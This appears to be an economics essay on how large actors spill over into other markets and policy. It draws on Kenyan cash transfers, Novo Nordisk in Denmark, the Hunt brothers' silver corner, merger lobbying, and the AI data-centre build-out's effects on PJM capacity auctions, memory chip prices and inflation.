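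Hulten's theorem converts a given change in productivity into a change in output, but it cannot predict how AI will change productivity by speeding up research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a forum post, objects that AI's largest effect will probably come through science and that the forecast leaves this out. If that is right, the formula is missing an input, and correcting it for large shocks would not fix the forecast.

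Looking only at total output can also obscure large effects on other markets. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030, but wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI. Workers move into other occupations, where wages grow faster than they otherwise would. Somebody who asked only about GDP would miss these wage changes, much as the mayor in the capital tax example missed the investors' losses. None of these forecasts focuses mainly on how building AI systems affects the markets for electricity, chips and credit. Those effects can arrive well before any gain in productivity.

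Governments already have to choose between the forecasts. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, included an AI productivity gain in its baseline for the first time. CSIS, a Washington think tank, warned in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* that recent productivity figures look more like the result of firms shedding workers they had kept since 2020 and 2021 than of AI.

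### Cash transfers in Kenya

Forecasts and simulations depend on their assumptions, so it is valuable to study a shock that researchers created themselves. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied one in Siaya, a rural county in western Kenya. Between 2014 and 2017, the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to over 10,500 poor households in an area of 653 villages. In the peak year, the transfers exceeded 15 percent of local GDP in the villages that received them.

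To measure effects on people who got nothing, the researchers randomised twice. They first assigned 68 groups of villages at random to high or low intensity. They then randomly chose two thirds of the villages in high-intensity groups and one third of those in low-intensity groups, and GiveDirectly paid every household in the chosen villages that had a thatched roof, a simple sign of poverty. The researchers could compare households that received nothing but lived near many recipients with similar households that lived near few. Comparing villages with and without transfers would not have been enough, because the average household had seven other villages within two kilometres and the money did not stay in the village where it arrived.

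Eighteen months after the transfers began, households that had received nothing were spending 13 percent more than they otherwise would have, about the same gain as recipients. They did this without running down their savings. Most of their extra income came from wages, since local businesses were selling more and paying more to workers.

Each dollar of transfers raised local output by about $2.50. The researchers estimate that people spend 76 cents of each extra dollar on things that local people produce. Those 76 cents become other people's income, and if they spend the same share of it locally, that adds another 58 cents. Six rounds of spending would add up to $2.56, and endless rounds would add up to $3.17.

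The transfers added an extra 15 percent of GDP, but prices rose by only 0.1 percent on average, and by less than 1 percent even when the transfers were largest. Egger and colleagues suggest that businesses had unused capacity, though they call this explanation speculative. The average business outside farming saw 1.9 customers an hour, and a typical shop or workshop had only its owner working there. A mill owner who spends much of the day waiting for someone to bring grain can serve twice as many customers without buying another mill or hiring anyone.

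Extra spending by a large actor raises prices for other buyers when supply is tight. When businesses have unused capacity, supply responds readily and prices change little, but sellers and their workers earn more. A small price impact is therefore poor evidence that a large actor has no spillovers beyond the original transaction.

It is less clear how far the result applies elsewhere. The money came from donors abroad, so nobody in Kenya paid taxes to finance it. The total was also less than 0.1 percent of Kenyan GDP, too little to affect the exchange rate or the central bank's decisions. A similar programme covering the whole country might well use up the mills' spare capacity. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, also co-founded GiveDirectly, although the team registered its analysis plans in advance.

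### Novo Nordisk and Denmark

A single company can affect an entire country's economy if the country is small enough. At its peak, the stock market value of Novo Nordisk, which makes the diabetes drug Ozempic and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, exceeded Denmark's annual GDP. Statistics Denmark reported that the economy grew by 1.7 percent in the first half of 2023 and would have shrunk by 0.3 percent without the pharmaceutical industry, which Novo Nordisk dominates.

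That comparison is itself a partial equilibrium calculation, because it removes the industry's output and leaves everything else unchanged. Without Novo Nordisk, many of its chemists and engineers would have worked for other companies, so Denmark would have lost less than the figures imply. But the suppliers that depend on the company would have sold less. The 2 percentage points therefore measure where growth occurred and are only a rough guide to what the company caused.

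Novo Nordisk's effect on money markets reached people with no connection to the drug industry. Denmark keeps its krone at a nearly fixed rate against the euro. When Novo Nordisk earns dollars and exchanges some of them for kroner to pay wages, taxes and dividends, it pushes the krone up. The central bank can resist by buying foreign currency or by keeping Danish interest rates below those of the euro area. In February 2023 it raised its main rate by 0.35 percentage points when the European Central Bank raised its own by 0.5, which widened the gap to 0.4 points. Bank economists linked part of the pressure on the krone to drug exports. Nobody can calculate the company's exact share from the interest rate, because shipping companies and pension funds also move the currency. An analyst who looked for Novo Nordisk's influence in the exchange rate would have found almost nothing, because the central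 bank held that rate nearly fixed and the effect appeared in interest rates instead.

The same links also spread a large company's setbacks. In July 2025 Novo Nordisk cut its sales forecast as competition in the American market grew, and its shares lost more than a fifth of their value in a day. The following month the Danish government lowered its 2025 economic growth forecast from 3 percent to 1.4 percent, partly because it expected weaker growth in drug exports. In September the company announced 9,000 job cuts, about 5,000 of them in Denmark. That is less than 0.2 percent of Danish jobs, so the company's troubles affected the growth figures far more than employment.

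### One-industry and economy-wide models

Policy analysts who cannot run an experiment often have to choose between a model of one industry and a model of the whole economy, which takes far more resources. In *PE vs GE*, a US International Trade Commission staff paper, Hallren, Nugent and Peters (2019) used a one-industry model to reanalyse two policies that other researchers had studied with economy-wide models.

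One policy made American power stations use 10 percent less coal per unit of electricity. The other put a 30 percent tariff on steel imports above a quota.

| Predicted effect | One-industry model | Economy-wide model |
|---|---|---|
| US emissions from coal, million tonnes | −246 | −204 |
| US emissions from oil and gas, million tonnes | −190 | +31 |
| US welfare, coal policy | −$0.017 billion | −$1.3 billion |
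| US steel output | +0.727% | +0.229% |
| US welfare, steel policy | −$0.18 million | +$10.6 million |

Hallren and colleagues conclude that the differences are economically small and that one-industry models are effective for shocks to a single industry. This fairly describes some of the results. The predictions for coal emissions are about 20 percent apart, and the gap in steel output is worth only $51 million in an industry with sales of $10.3 billion.

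The other coal results fit the conclusion less well. Emissions from oil and gas rise in the economy-wide model but fall in the one-industry model, because that model does not include power companies switching to other fuels. For a 10 percent cut in coal use, the welfare loss in the one-industry model is about a seventy-sixth of that in the economy-wide model. For a 50 percent cut, the loss is $89.9 billion in the economy-wide model and still about $0.02 billion in the one-industry model. As with the taxed good and its close substitute, the narrow model is most accurate in the market where the policy acts and least accurate in closely related markets.

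The comparison cannot show which model is more accurate, because both columns are predictions. Economy-wide models also rest on many more assumptions, which can be wrong. Hallren and colleagues cite a review of forecasts for the North American Free Trade Agreement in which the one-market predictions of farm trade were more accurate, although they tended to underestimate its growth. Another review found that economy-wide estimates of the cost of European farm support averaged about three times the one-market estimates, mostly because they assumed that farmers respond more strongly to prices. Two models may therefore differ mainly because they use different elasticities rather than because they cover different numbers of markets.

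### Why size alone does not settle it

In a 1987 study that Hallren and colleagues review, Kokoski and Smith simulated the economic effects of climate change. A single-market measure gave reasonable estimates of the welfare loss even when costs rose a good deal in one industry, but it could be badly wrong when smaller increases hit several industries together. The number of industries affected can therefore matter more to the measure's accuracy than the size of the cost increase in each. Similarly, an AI system that makes one industry much more productive may be easier to analyse one market at a time than one that makes every office slightly more productive, even if their total effects are equal.

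Capacity is another condition, and it often changes as a project grows. *From Micro to Macro Development* (Buera, Kaboski and Townsend, 2021) discusses what happens when governments extend a successful small trial to a whole country. If the programme needs something scarce, such as skilled labour, everyone competes for it and the benefit per person shrinks. Economies of scale can instead raise the benefit per person. Price changes may also redistribute the gains, leaving some people outside the programme worse off. The trial alone cannot show which of these effects is strongest.

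Spillovers can weaken or strengthen over time. They can weaken as buyers find substitutes and workers change industries, which is why the losses simulated by Baqaee and Farhi are smaller when labour can move. They can strengthen if companies invest less. Baqaee reports that a US trade war could lower American consumption by 0.6 percent if the stock of machines and buildings stays the same, but by 2.6 percent once companies have built fewer of them because investment goods are more expensive.

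Two buyers who each take a third of a market can therefore have very different effects outside it. Suppose one buys a grain that farmers can easily grow more of and millers can replace with other grains, and it spreads its purchases over several years. An analyst could probably study that market alone for most purposes. Suppose the other buys an input that dozens of industries cannot operate without, and the few plants that can make it are already running at full capacity. Its orders could halt production in industries it has never dealt with, even if it spent a small fraction of what the grain buyer spends.

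## When policy responds to an actor's size

A government is likely to respond when one buyer's orders halt production in a dozen other industries. Yet an economist studying one market holds taxes, export rules and the rules of exchanges fixed, among other things. This is safe when the buyer is a bakery, since laws change slowly and no legislature will pass one because a bakery has doubled its flour order. It is not safe when the buyer takes a third of the world's wheat, since those purchases may prompt an export ban.

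Policy also responds less smoothly than prices. Each extra tonne of wheat bought moves the price a little, but a law usually stays the same while a problem grows, then changes all at once. An economist who used ten quiet years of data to estimate how wheat purchases affect export rules would find no effect, and that estimate would appear correct until the government imposed an export ban. Fisher and Ando's theorems on weak links are little help here because they apply strictly only to linear systems.

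Large actors affect policy in two ways. They influence it deliberately, such as by lobbying, donating to candidates or threatening to move jobs elsewhere. Their ordinary business can also prompt responses they did not seek, as when a government rescues them, regulates them or gives in to public anger about them.

### From small trials to large reforms

Estimates from small-scale comparisons can mislead governments about large reforms for two reasons, Acemoglu argued in *Theory, General Equilibrium and Political Economy in Development Economics* (2010). The first is that large reforms change prices and wages. Economists usually measure the return to schooling by comparing people who stayed in school longer with others in the same labour market. If much of the population stays longer, educated workers become less scarce and their wage advantage may shrink. That advantage fell sharply in the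 Palestinian territories after a large school-building programme.

The second reason is that large reforms provoke political responses from people who stand to lose or gain income or power. In 1971 Ghana was short of foreign currency, partly because its prime minister, Kofi Busia, had kept the exchange rate too high. On 27 December he signed an agreement with the International Monetary Fund that included a massive devaluation. Within days the army overthrew him, and the new ruler reversed the devaluation. Acemoglu sees little doubt that devaluing was good economics. But Ghana's politicians rewarded their supporters partly by controlling prices and the exchange rate, and a leader who lost those supporters was vulnerable to both voters and the army. Even a perfect estimate of how devaluation affects exports would have been a poor forecast for Ghana in 1972. But coups have many causes, and one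 case can't show how often reforms fail in this way.

A reform can also survive and change who holds power afterwards. Acemoglu and Robinson (2013), in *Economics versus Politics*, describe this with a model of two periods. Let x₁ be today's policy, x₂ the policy that politics will produce later, and p the balance of political power at that time. If W₁ and W₂ are society's welfare in the two periods, the full effect of a small change in today's policy is

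dW₁/dx₁ + (dW₂/dx₂) × (dx₂/dp) × (dp/dx₁)

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis measures only a policy's direct effect on welfare. It leaves out the indirect effect, which is the effect of today's policy on the balance of power, times the effect of that balance on later policy, times the effect of later policy on welfare. Acemoglu and Robinson think this indirect effect is most likely to be harmful when a reform strengthens an already dominant group or weakens that group's opponents.

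Acemoglu and Robinson's comparison of two mining booms suggests that the most efficient arrangement can have the worst political effects. When anyone may mine, people dig too much too soon, so an economist might recommend giving the whole deposit to one large company. After prospectors found gold in Australia in 1851, the British authorities instead let anyone dig for a fee of 30 shillings a month. The many small miners organised to protect their interests, which, Acemoglu and Robinson argue, helped Australia to become democratic. In Sierra Leone, large and very profitable diamond interests had the opposite effect. The two countries differed in many other ways, and Acemoglu and Robinson describe their examples as mainly illustrative.

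### What a rule is worth to a large actor

Suppose a government charges a $2 levy on each tonne of imported wheat. A campaign to abolish it costs $1 million and has a one in ten chance of success. A bakery chain that imports 10,000 tonnes a year would save $20,000 a year without the levy, so the campaign is worth $2,000 to it for each year of savings. A company that imports 100 million tonnes a year would save $200 million, so the campaign is worth $20 million to it for each year of savings. Even if the company had to spend ten times as much because its size attracted opponents, its expected savings would exceed the cost within a year.

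Ten thousand such chains would together have the same stake as the company. But each would save its $20,000 whether or not it helped pay for the campaign, so each would have a reason to leave the cost to the others. Trade associations exist partly to solve this problem.

Market power can make a rule more valuable to firms even if the amount of business stays the same. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*, show this with a model in which two rivals lobby for a rule, such as a tariff on imports, that increases demand for their product. Suppose that the customer willing to pay the most would pay $60 more than a unit costs to make, and that each extra unit sold lowers the price by a dollar. The two firms together earn $800. If the rule raises what every customer will pay by $3, their joint profit rises by $82. If the firms merge, they earn $900, and the same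 rule adds about $92. The rule is worth an eighth more to the merged firm because the two rivals would have competed away part of the benefit.

Cowgill and colleagues tested the prediction on American data from 1999 to 2017. A company that buys another also acquires its lobbyists, so a simple comparison would be misleading. To avoid this, they treated companies that would eventually merge as one unit from the start, which gave them about 12,000 units. They then compared each unit's total lobbying before and after the merger, controlling for its revenue. They also used a second method based on economy-wide waves of mergers, which affect some companies more than others.

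After the average merger, lobbying rose by $70,000 to $180,000 per half-year, or about 15 to 35 percent of what merging firms typically spent. Only 8 percent of firms lobbied at the start of the period. A merger raised the chance that a company would set up its first in-house lobbying team by 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points, and companies that had set one up lobbied in 87 percent of the remaining half-years. Campaign donations also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant in every test. The association with lobbying was stronger for mergers between large companies and for mergers within one industry, as the model predicts.

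Mergers are not random, so something else could explain part of the increase in lobbying. Companies might lobby to get a merger approved, but Cowgill and colleagues found little sign of a rise before mergers. A merged company might also be defending itself against new political attacks, but a measure based on companies' calls with investors showed no increase in political risk. An earlier study by McCarty and Shahshahani is harder to reconcile with their findings, because it found no strong relationship between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is. Equitable Growth adds, in *New research suggests connections between market concentration and the exercise of political power*, that lobbying budgets may be a poor guide to influence, since merged companies may also get better at exerting it in other ways. The study by Cowgill and colleagues is good evidence that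 companies try harder to influence policy after they merge, but it does not establish that they succeed more often.

Lobbying budgets do not record threats to leave. A shop that pays 1 percent of a region's wages can threaten to close without alarming anyone. A company that pays a third of them may not need to make a threat, because officials can work out what its departure would cost and offer it a tax break in advance. In such cases it is hard to tell whether the company deliberately influenced officials or they acted without being asked.

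### The Hunt brothers' silver

Bunker and Herbert Hunt, the sons of a Texas oilman, began buying silver in the early 1970s, when it cost about $2 an ounce, which they thought was too cheap. By the end of July 1979 they and a company linked to the family controlled about 123 million ounces, and silver cost about $9 an ounce, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *The Silver Crisis of 1980* (1982). Over the next five months they added another 72 million ounces, and the price rose to about $35. Their 195 million ounces were about 15 percent of the estimated world stock and more than American industry used in a year.

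About half of this was in futures, which are contracts to buy silver on a later date at a price agreed now. The buyer puts down only a deposit, called margin. At the end of 1979, a deposit of $30,000 was enough to control 5,000 ounces worth more than $170,000. Each day, the buyer receives cash if the contract's price has risen and pays if it has fallen. The Hunts gained or lost about $97 million on their futures for every dollar the price moved.

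When Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) in 1974, it urged regulators to act on silver, but for years neither the commission nor the exchanges limited how much silver one trader could hold through futures (Berkovitz, 2010, *Speculative Position Limits and Metals*). The Chicago Board of Trade set a limit in October 1979. On 7 January 1980 Comex, the main New York exchange, limited each trader to 2,000 contracts, or 10 million ounces. Comex explained that because the supply of available silver was shrinking, the "previously acceptable magnitude of positions became unacceptable".

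Silver peaked at just over $50 on 17 January, when the Hunts' position was worth more than $9.8 billion on paper. On 21 January Comex banned all trades in silver futures except those that closed existing positions or hedged a genuine business risk. The Chicago exchange brought in a similar rule the next day, and the price fell by about $10 to $34. In February Comex doubled the deposit on the largest positions to $60,000 a contract.

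The new rules were probably not the only cause of the fall. High prices had already reduced industrial demand, and people were queuing to sell family heirlooms and old coins, as the Los Angeles Times later recalled. The price also stayed between $31 and $38.50 for six weeks after the first drop, while the rules were in force. During those weeks the Hunts borrowed heavily to meet margin payments and to pay for silver they had agreed to buy. Their silver debts rose from $522 million in mid-January to $1.4 billion in late March. But several banks turned them down in February and March, including Barclays, which reasoned that the Hunts were offering so much silver as security that selling it would push the price down and might leave the loan uncovered.

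The price started falling again on 10 March and reached $10.80 on 27 March. By then the Hunts had told their brokers they could not pay. The brokers had guaranteed the contracts, so they had to pay the exchanges' clearing houses themselves. Bache, one of the largest brokers, asked Comex for relief, and on 26 March Comex cut its margin requirements by a third, which freed about $80 million for Bache. If Bache had closed the Hunts' accounts at the next day's prices and recovered nothing more from the family, it would have lost about $120 million. Its parent company reported a net worth of $154 million that summer.

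The SEC's staff thought the failure of even one such broker could have set off a chain reaction among clearing houses, banks and other brokers. Paul Volcker, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, spent part of the following weekend discussing the danger with senior bankers. Eventually, 13 banks lent $1.1 billion to an oil company owned by Hunt family trusts, and the company paid off the brothers' silver debts.

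The exchanges changed their rules twice because of the Hunts' size, first to restrain the brothers and then to relieve their brokers. The Hunts complained that some of the exchange governors who voted for the restrictions, or their firms, had bet on a lower price. A CFTC review found no proof of a conflict of interest. After the crisis, the CFTC required exchanges to set position limits for all commodities that did not already have federal ones, so the response extended to markets unrelated to silver.

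In 1988 a federal jury found that the Hunts had conspired to corner the silver market, and Bunker Hunt settled the CFTC's charges the next year without admitting or denying them, as the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported. But even if the Hunts were steering the price, they did not want the new rules. Anyone who valued their silver at $9.8 billion in January 1980 was assuming that neither the price nor the exchanges' rules would change. Selling that much silver would have pushed the price down, and the rules were already changing.

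### Planning around the response

An actor that expects a response like this may decide to stay smaller. In the earlier example of a company buying wheat, another tonne adds 100 − q dollars to its profit when it has bought q million tonnes, so with fixed rules it should buy 100 million. Now suppose that beyond 60 million tonnes, every further million raises the chance of an export ban by half a percentage point, and that a ban would cost the company $2 billion. Its expected profit, in millions of dollars, is

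100q − q²/2 − 2,000 × 0.005 × (q − 60)

Each extra tonne now adds $10 to the expected cost of a ban, so the company should stop at 90 million tonnes. Its expected profit is then $4.65 billion, compared with $4.6 billion if it buys 100 million.

The company never contacts a government, but it still meets the test for steering. It would buy another 10 million tonnes if its purchases had no effect on the chance of a ban, so it is holding back to influence what governments do. Most people would welcome this kind of steering, and it shows that steering need not involve pressure or deceit.

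The example also supports the modelling claim, since the company needs to know how governments respond to its purchases. That is harder to learn than how wheat affects maize, because maize prices move every day, while an export ban may have no precedent. The Hunts had traded silver futures for years without a limit, but they could learn little from that experience about what the exchanges would do in January 1980.

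### When size is a political handicap

Large actors cannot always block policies they oppose. The Hunts, one of the richest families in America, opposed limits on speculators and lost, as did Bache. The US government sued Standard Oil because of its dominance of the oil industry, and in 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the company's break-up.

Large companies also lobby against one another. Cowgill and colleagues note that their prediction that mergers increase lobbying can reverse when a rule helps one firm at another's expense. Suppose a market leader spends $5 million lobbying for such a rule and a challenger spends $4 million lobbying against it. If the two merge, the challenger's campaign ends and the leader has less need to lobby. Recorded lobbying falls, although the merged company may have more influence than either firm had. A company with a low lobbying budget may therefore have little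 influence, or it may have no opponents left.

The finding that political risk does not rise after mergers suggests that hostile responses are uncommon for ordinary companies. It is weaker evidence about the very largest companies, because the average merger is far too small to worry legislators, and American antitrust authorities did not scrutinise most mergers in the years studied.

Whether policy moves for or against a large actor probably depends on who bears the cost of the actor's behaviour. A tariff that adds a cent to every loaf may be worth millions to one company, and few shoppers will notice it or organise against it. The rise in the silver price hurt people who noticed at once and could respond. The jeweller Tiffany ran a newspaper advertisement against the hoarding of silver, headed "Unconscionable", and some of the traders losing money had colleagues on the board of the exchange.

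## The AI build-out as a test

The companies building data centres for AI buy electricity and chips in markets that almost everyone else uses. Four of them (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) were on course to invest $720 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres, according to the Associated Press' *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* (2026). The build-out therefore tests whether an industry's effects stay within its own domain when it grows faster than its suppliers can.

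### How a capacity auction works

PJM Interconnection, the largest US grid operator, serves about 67 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. It runs a market for electricity and a separate auction for capacity, which is a plant owner's commitment to have the plant available when demand is highest. A plant that runs only on a few very hot or very cold days may not sell enough electricity to cover its costs, so without capacity payments its owner might close it.

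*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, describes how PJM buys capacity. PJM forecasts a year's highest demand, normally about three years ahead, and adds a reserve so that supply should fall short on only about one day in ten years. Plant owners state the price at which they would commit their capacity. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first, until they meet a demand curve that it has drawn itself, and pays every accepted plant the same price. The companies that sell electricity to homes and businesses pay for the capacity and pass the cost on to their customers.

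PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) shows that the price rose about ninefold from one auction to the next and has stayed high since. The last column below shows how much of the total Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, attributes to data centres.

| Year starting in June | Price per megawatt per day | Total charges | Attributed to data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
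| 2024 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | – |
| 2025 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion |
| 2026 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion |
| 2027 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2028 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion |

The owner of a plant with 500 megawatts of capacity would receive about $5 million for the first of these years and $59 million for the last.

### Why a few percent of demand matters so much

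PJM's demand curve is very steep. Lahvis and colleagues explain that the price is at its maximum if PJM can get only 99 percent of the capacity it requires, falls to half the maximum at 101.5 percent, and reaches zero at 106 percent.

Suppose PJM requires 100,000 megawatts, the maximum price is $300 per megawatt per day, and the region has 103,000 megawatts of plants whose owners will accept any price. The price is then $100, and customers pay $3.8 billion a year. If data centres raise the requirement by 3 percent and nobody can build a new plant in time, the price rises to $240 and the annual bill to $9.0 billion for the same plants. The data centres pay about $260 million of this, and everyone else pays $5 billion more than before.

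Even one more 100-megawatt data centre raises the price in such a market by nearly $6. This adds about $219 million to the annual bill, of which the data centre's owner pays about $9 million.

The real auctions behave in much the same way. In the auction for 2026, demand from data centres and other large new users raised total payments by 82.1 percent but capacity by only 0.7 percent, according to the monitor's figures in Lahvis and colleagues. The price must therefore have risen by about 81 percent, which implies an elasticity of supply of roughly 0.01. At that elasticity, even a buyer with 1 percent of the market counts as large, because by the earlier formula each extra unit effectively costs it twice the price.

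### What the monitor's figure measures

To attribute charges to data centres, the monitor calculates what each auction would have cost without their demand and subtracts that from the actual cost. In the example, this attributes $5.3 billion of the $9.0 billion, or 58 percent, to data centres, although they make up 3 percent of the requirement. The monitor's president, Joseph Bowring, told the trade publication Utility Dive that the figure for the last four real auctions was $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46 percent.

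Most of the data centres responsible may not exist yet. In PJM's December 2025 auction, $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centres was for ones not yet built, Utility Dive reported. PJM has to buy capacity for them in advance, so a forecast of their demand raises prices even if it turns out to be wrong. Lahvis and colleagues compare forecast and actual large new loads in seven of PJM's zones in the summer of 2025. Actual loads were 12 to 14 percent above forecast in two zones and 2 to 12 percent below it in two others. In the remaining three, the expected loads did not appear at all.

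The attributed amount is also mostly a transfer from customers to plant owners, so it largely cancels out in Harberger's formula for total welfare. The monitor estimated that the owner of a typical combined-cycle gas plant would save about $149 per megawatt per day by closing it. The auction for 2025 paid $270, so many existing plants would have stayed open for less. Customers also don't pay the whole $16.4 billion at the auction price, because some suppliers own power plants or have fixed their costs by contract.

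Data centers account for a much smaller share of total wholesale costs. The monitor put that share at 9 percent for the year up to August, when total wholesale costs rose 46 percent to $56.7 billion (Howland, 2026). One reason the share is so much smaller is that capacity is only a fraction of wholesale costs, which also include the electricity itself and the transmission lines. Wholesale costs are in turn only part of retail bills (PJM, 2026).

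Average electricity bills in New Jersey still rose by 17 to 20 percent in 2025, partly because of the capacity auctions. But the effect seems to depend heavily on local conditions. The consultancy report *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (E3, 2026) cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found only a small average increase in retail rates in a group of US counties after their first data centre arrived. Where there is spare capacity, as with the idle mills in Kenya, the price need not rise much.

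### Is PJM to blame?

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros put most of the blame on PJM in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (2026). They write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own model of the electricity grid. The firm's team spent six months reconstructing the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs and how much each plant provides. They conclude that PJM's existing plants provide about 4 gigawatts (4,000 megawatts) more than it counts, because turbines work more efficiently in cold air and many owners have protected their plants better since a severe winter storm in 2022. They estimate that the error cost customers about $12 billion between 2025 and 2027.

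They also object to the auction's design. Its contracts last only one year and start too soon after the auction for anyone to build a plant in time. Because PJM doesn't separate new plants from old ones, a price high enough to attract a new plant also goes to every existing plant.

PJM replies that there is too little evidence that plant owners have solved the problem of many plants failing at once in winter. Lahvis and colleagues note that E3, which PJM hired to review its model, found several things to improve but judged the model generally reasonable. The dispute is hard for outsiders to settle because E3 and SemiAnalysis both have a commercial interest in the subject, and because the answer depends on how much weight to give a few extreme storms.

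But suppose Boswall and colleagues are right about the undercount. For 2025, they estimate that better modelling would have saved $6.7 billion, while the monitor attributes $9.3 billion to data centres. These add up to $16 billion, more than the $14.7 billion in total charges.

Both estimates can still be correct. In the earlier example, removing the data centres would cut the $9.0 billion bill by $5.3 billion. If PJM instead found 3,000 megawatts of existing plants that it had overlooked, the price would fall to about $103 and the bill would fall by $5.0 billion. Either change alone would end the shortage, so each would remove more than half of the bill. The same is true of plant closures and rule changes. E3 estimates that growth in demand, mainly from data centres, caused about half of the price increase for 2025, and that these other changes caused the rest. That split depends on how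 the analyst chooses to divide an effect that the causes produced jointly.

An error in PJM's model is therefore not evidence that data centres had little effect. The error may have made their effect larger by leaving the market closer to a shortage when they arrived. PJM also expects peak demand to rise by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centres accounting for about 30 of those gigawatts. In the latest auction PJM was 6.8 gigawatts short of its requirement, and it would still have been about 3 gigawatts short with the additional capacity that Boswall and colleagues found.

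### Waiting for new power plants

Marshall would have expected high prices to bring in more supply eventually, as more people learned to fish. So far, high prices in PJM's auctions have brought in very little. In the July 2026 auction, new plants and upgrades to existing ones provided 525 megawatts, less than 0.4 percent of the total. Utility Dive reported that the shortfall grew from about 210 megawatts in the auction for 2026 to about 6,520 in the auction for 2027. It then rose to 6,831 in the auction for 2028. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the shortfall for 2027 to the surge in data centre demand and problems in global supply chains.

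A company can open a data centre within two or three years. Planning and permits alone take at least three and a half years for a conventional power plant. New gas projects have waited an average of 7.4 years between applying to connect to PJM's grid and getting a connection agreement.

The developer of a gas plant also needs a turbine. Three companies make most of the large ones, and they have long backlogs, in part because data centres have increased demand for electricity worldwide. The estimated cost of building a gas plant has risen from about $1,100 per kilowatt in 2022 to about $3,000 in early 2026. The turbine makers are expanding cautiously because earlier booms left them with too many factories. The build-out has therefore increased both the need for new power plants and the cost of building them.

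The capacity price no longer shows how tight the market is, because it has been limited in the last three auctions. PJM agreed to the temporary limit with Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, after the auction for 2025. When PJM simulated the latest auction without the limit, the price rose to $555 in most of the region. Customers would have paid $13.3 billion more, for a total of $29.7 billion, but PJM would have obtained only 77 more megawatts for that year. The simulation assumes that plant owners would have made the same offers without the limit, which PJM says it cannot know.

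When the price is at its limit, another data centre cannot raise it. The extra demand adds to the shortfall instead, leaving PJM with a thinner reserve and a greater risk of blackouts. Someone who studied only the price would conclude that new data centres had stopped affecting other customers. The krone's nearly fixed exchange rate hid Novo Nordisk's influence in the same way.

### Memory chips

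Data centres and personal computers both need memory chips, just as wheat and barley both need farmland. The Associated Press reported in July that JPMorgan Chase economists estimated the cost of some memory chips would rise by as much as 400 percent between 2024 and the end of 2026.

In June 2026 Apple raised the prices of its laptops and iPads by about 15 to 25 percent. One MacBook went from $1,699 to $1,999. On the same day Microsoft said its Xbox game console would cost $100 more. Sony, Dell and HP have also raised prices. Apple blamed the expansion of AI data centres and said it had "never seen a component price increase this much, this quickly".

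Sraffa's objection, that one-market analysis leaves out the higher costs of other industries, applies here almost exactly. An increase of 400 percent means that the price is five times as high. If a laptop contained $75 of memory, its maker would have to pay another $300, as much as Apple added to the price of that MacBook. (Apple has not published what its memory costs, and it may also have raised prices for other reasons.)

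Chips are also easier to transport than electricity. A household in PJM's region pays more for capacity because only nearby power plants can serve it, while a laptop buyer in a country with no AI data centres still pays a price that depends on the world market for memory.

### Inflation, interest rates and output

Many economists expected AI investment to add about half a percentage point to core consumer prices by the end of 2026. A household that spends $50,000 a year on the goods and services those prices cover would then pay about $250 more. Core prices leave out food and energy, so the half point does not include higher electricity bills.

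Half a point is small compared with the inflation of 2021 to 2023, which peaked at 9.1 percent. But it came at a bad time for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which aims for 2 percent inflation. Core inflation on its preferred measure was 3.4 percent in May 2026, and inflation had been above the target for more than five years. The Fed usually ignores a temporary rise in prices, because the rise may be over before higher interest rates take effect. This time, tariffs, an oil shock from the war with Iran and AI investment came one after another, and an economist at JPMorgan told the Associated Press that a series of shocks worries the Fed more than one or two.

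In July, economists therefore thought the Fed might raise interest rates later in the year. Its chair, Kevin Warsh, has argued that AI will eventually reduce inflation by making the economy more efficient. He acknowledged on 1 July that AI investment was increasing demand for now, but would not estimate how much it would add to inflation.

If the Fed did raise rates by a quarter of a point, somebody taking out a $300,000 mortgage at the higher rate would pay about $750 more in interest in the first year. That person may have no connection to AI and live far from any data centre. It would be hard to attribute the $750 to the build-out, since the Fed responds to inflation as a whole and the other shocks contributed to it too. The link between the build-out and mortgage costs is also much less certain than the links through electricity and memory, where the buyers compete directly for the same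 supply.

The effect on total output is probably modest as well. The $720 billion that the four companies planned to invest is a little over 2 percent of US GDP, but not all of it adds to that GDP. Some of the data centres are abroad, and imported chips and servers count as other countries' production. Many of the electricians and engineers on the American sites would otherwise have been building something else. As with Anthropic's scenarios for wages, the change in the total can be small while particular groups gain or lose a lot.

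### Electricity bills and politics

Higher electricity bills have made PJM's auctions a major political issue in the states it serves. In August 2025 New Jersey approved a resolution ordering its regulator to investigate the capacity market, and the next month governors from the region formed a group to press their interests with PJM. On 4 March 2026 Google, Meta, Microsoft and other data centre companies promised at the White House to protect consumers from price rises caused by the companies' energy needs. Bowring told Utility Dive that the companies could not keep this promise under PJM's current rules, because data centres and households buy capacity in the same auction and pay the same price.

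In July, PJM's board proposed an additional auction and plans to curtail data centres (Howland, 2026, *PJM board proposes backstop capacity auction, data center curtailment plans*). Four months later, the monitor and several states' ratepayer advocates urged PJM to postpone December's ordinary auction until it removed data centres from the forecast. They warned that customers could otherwise pay billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

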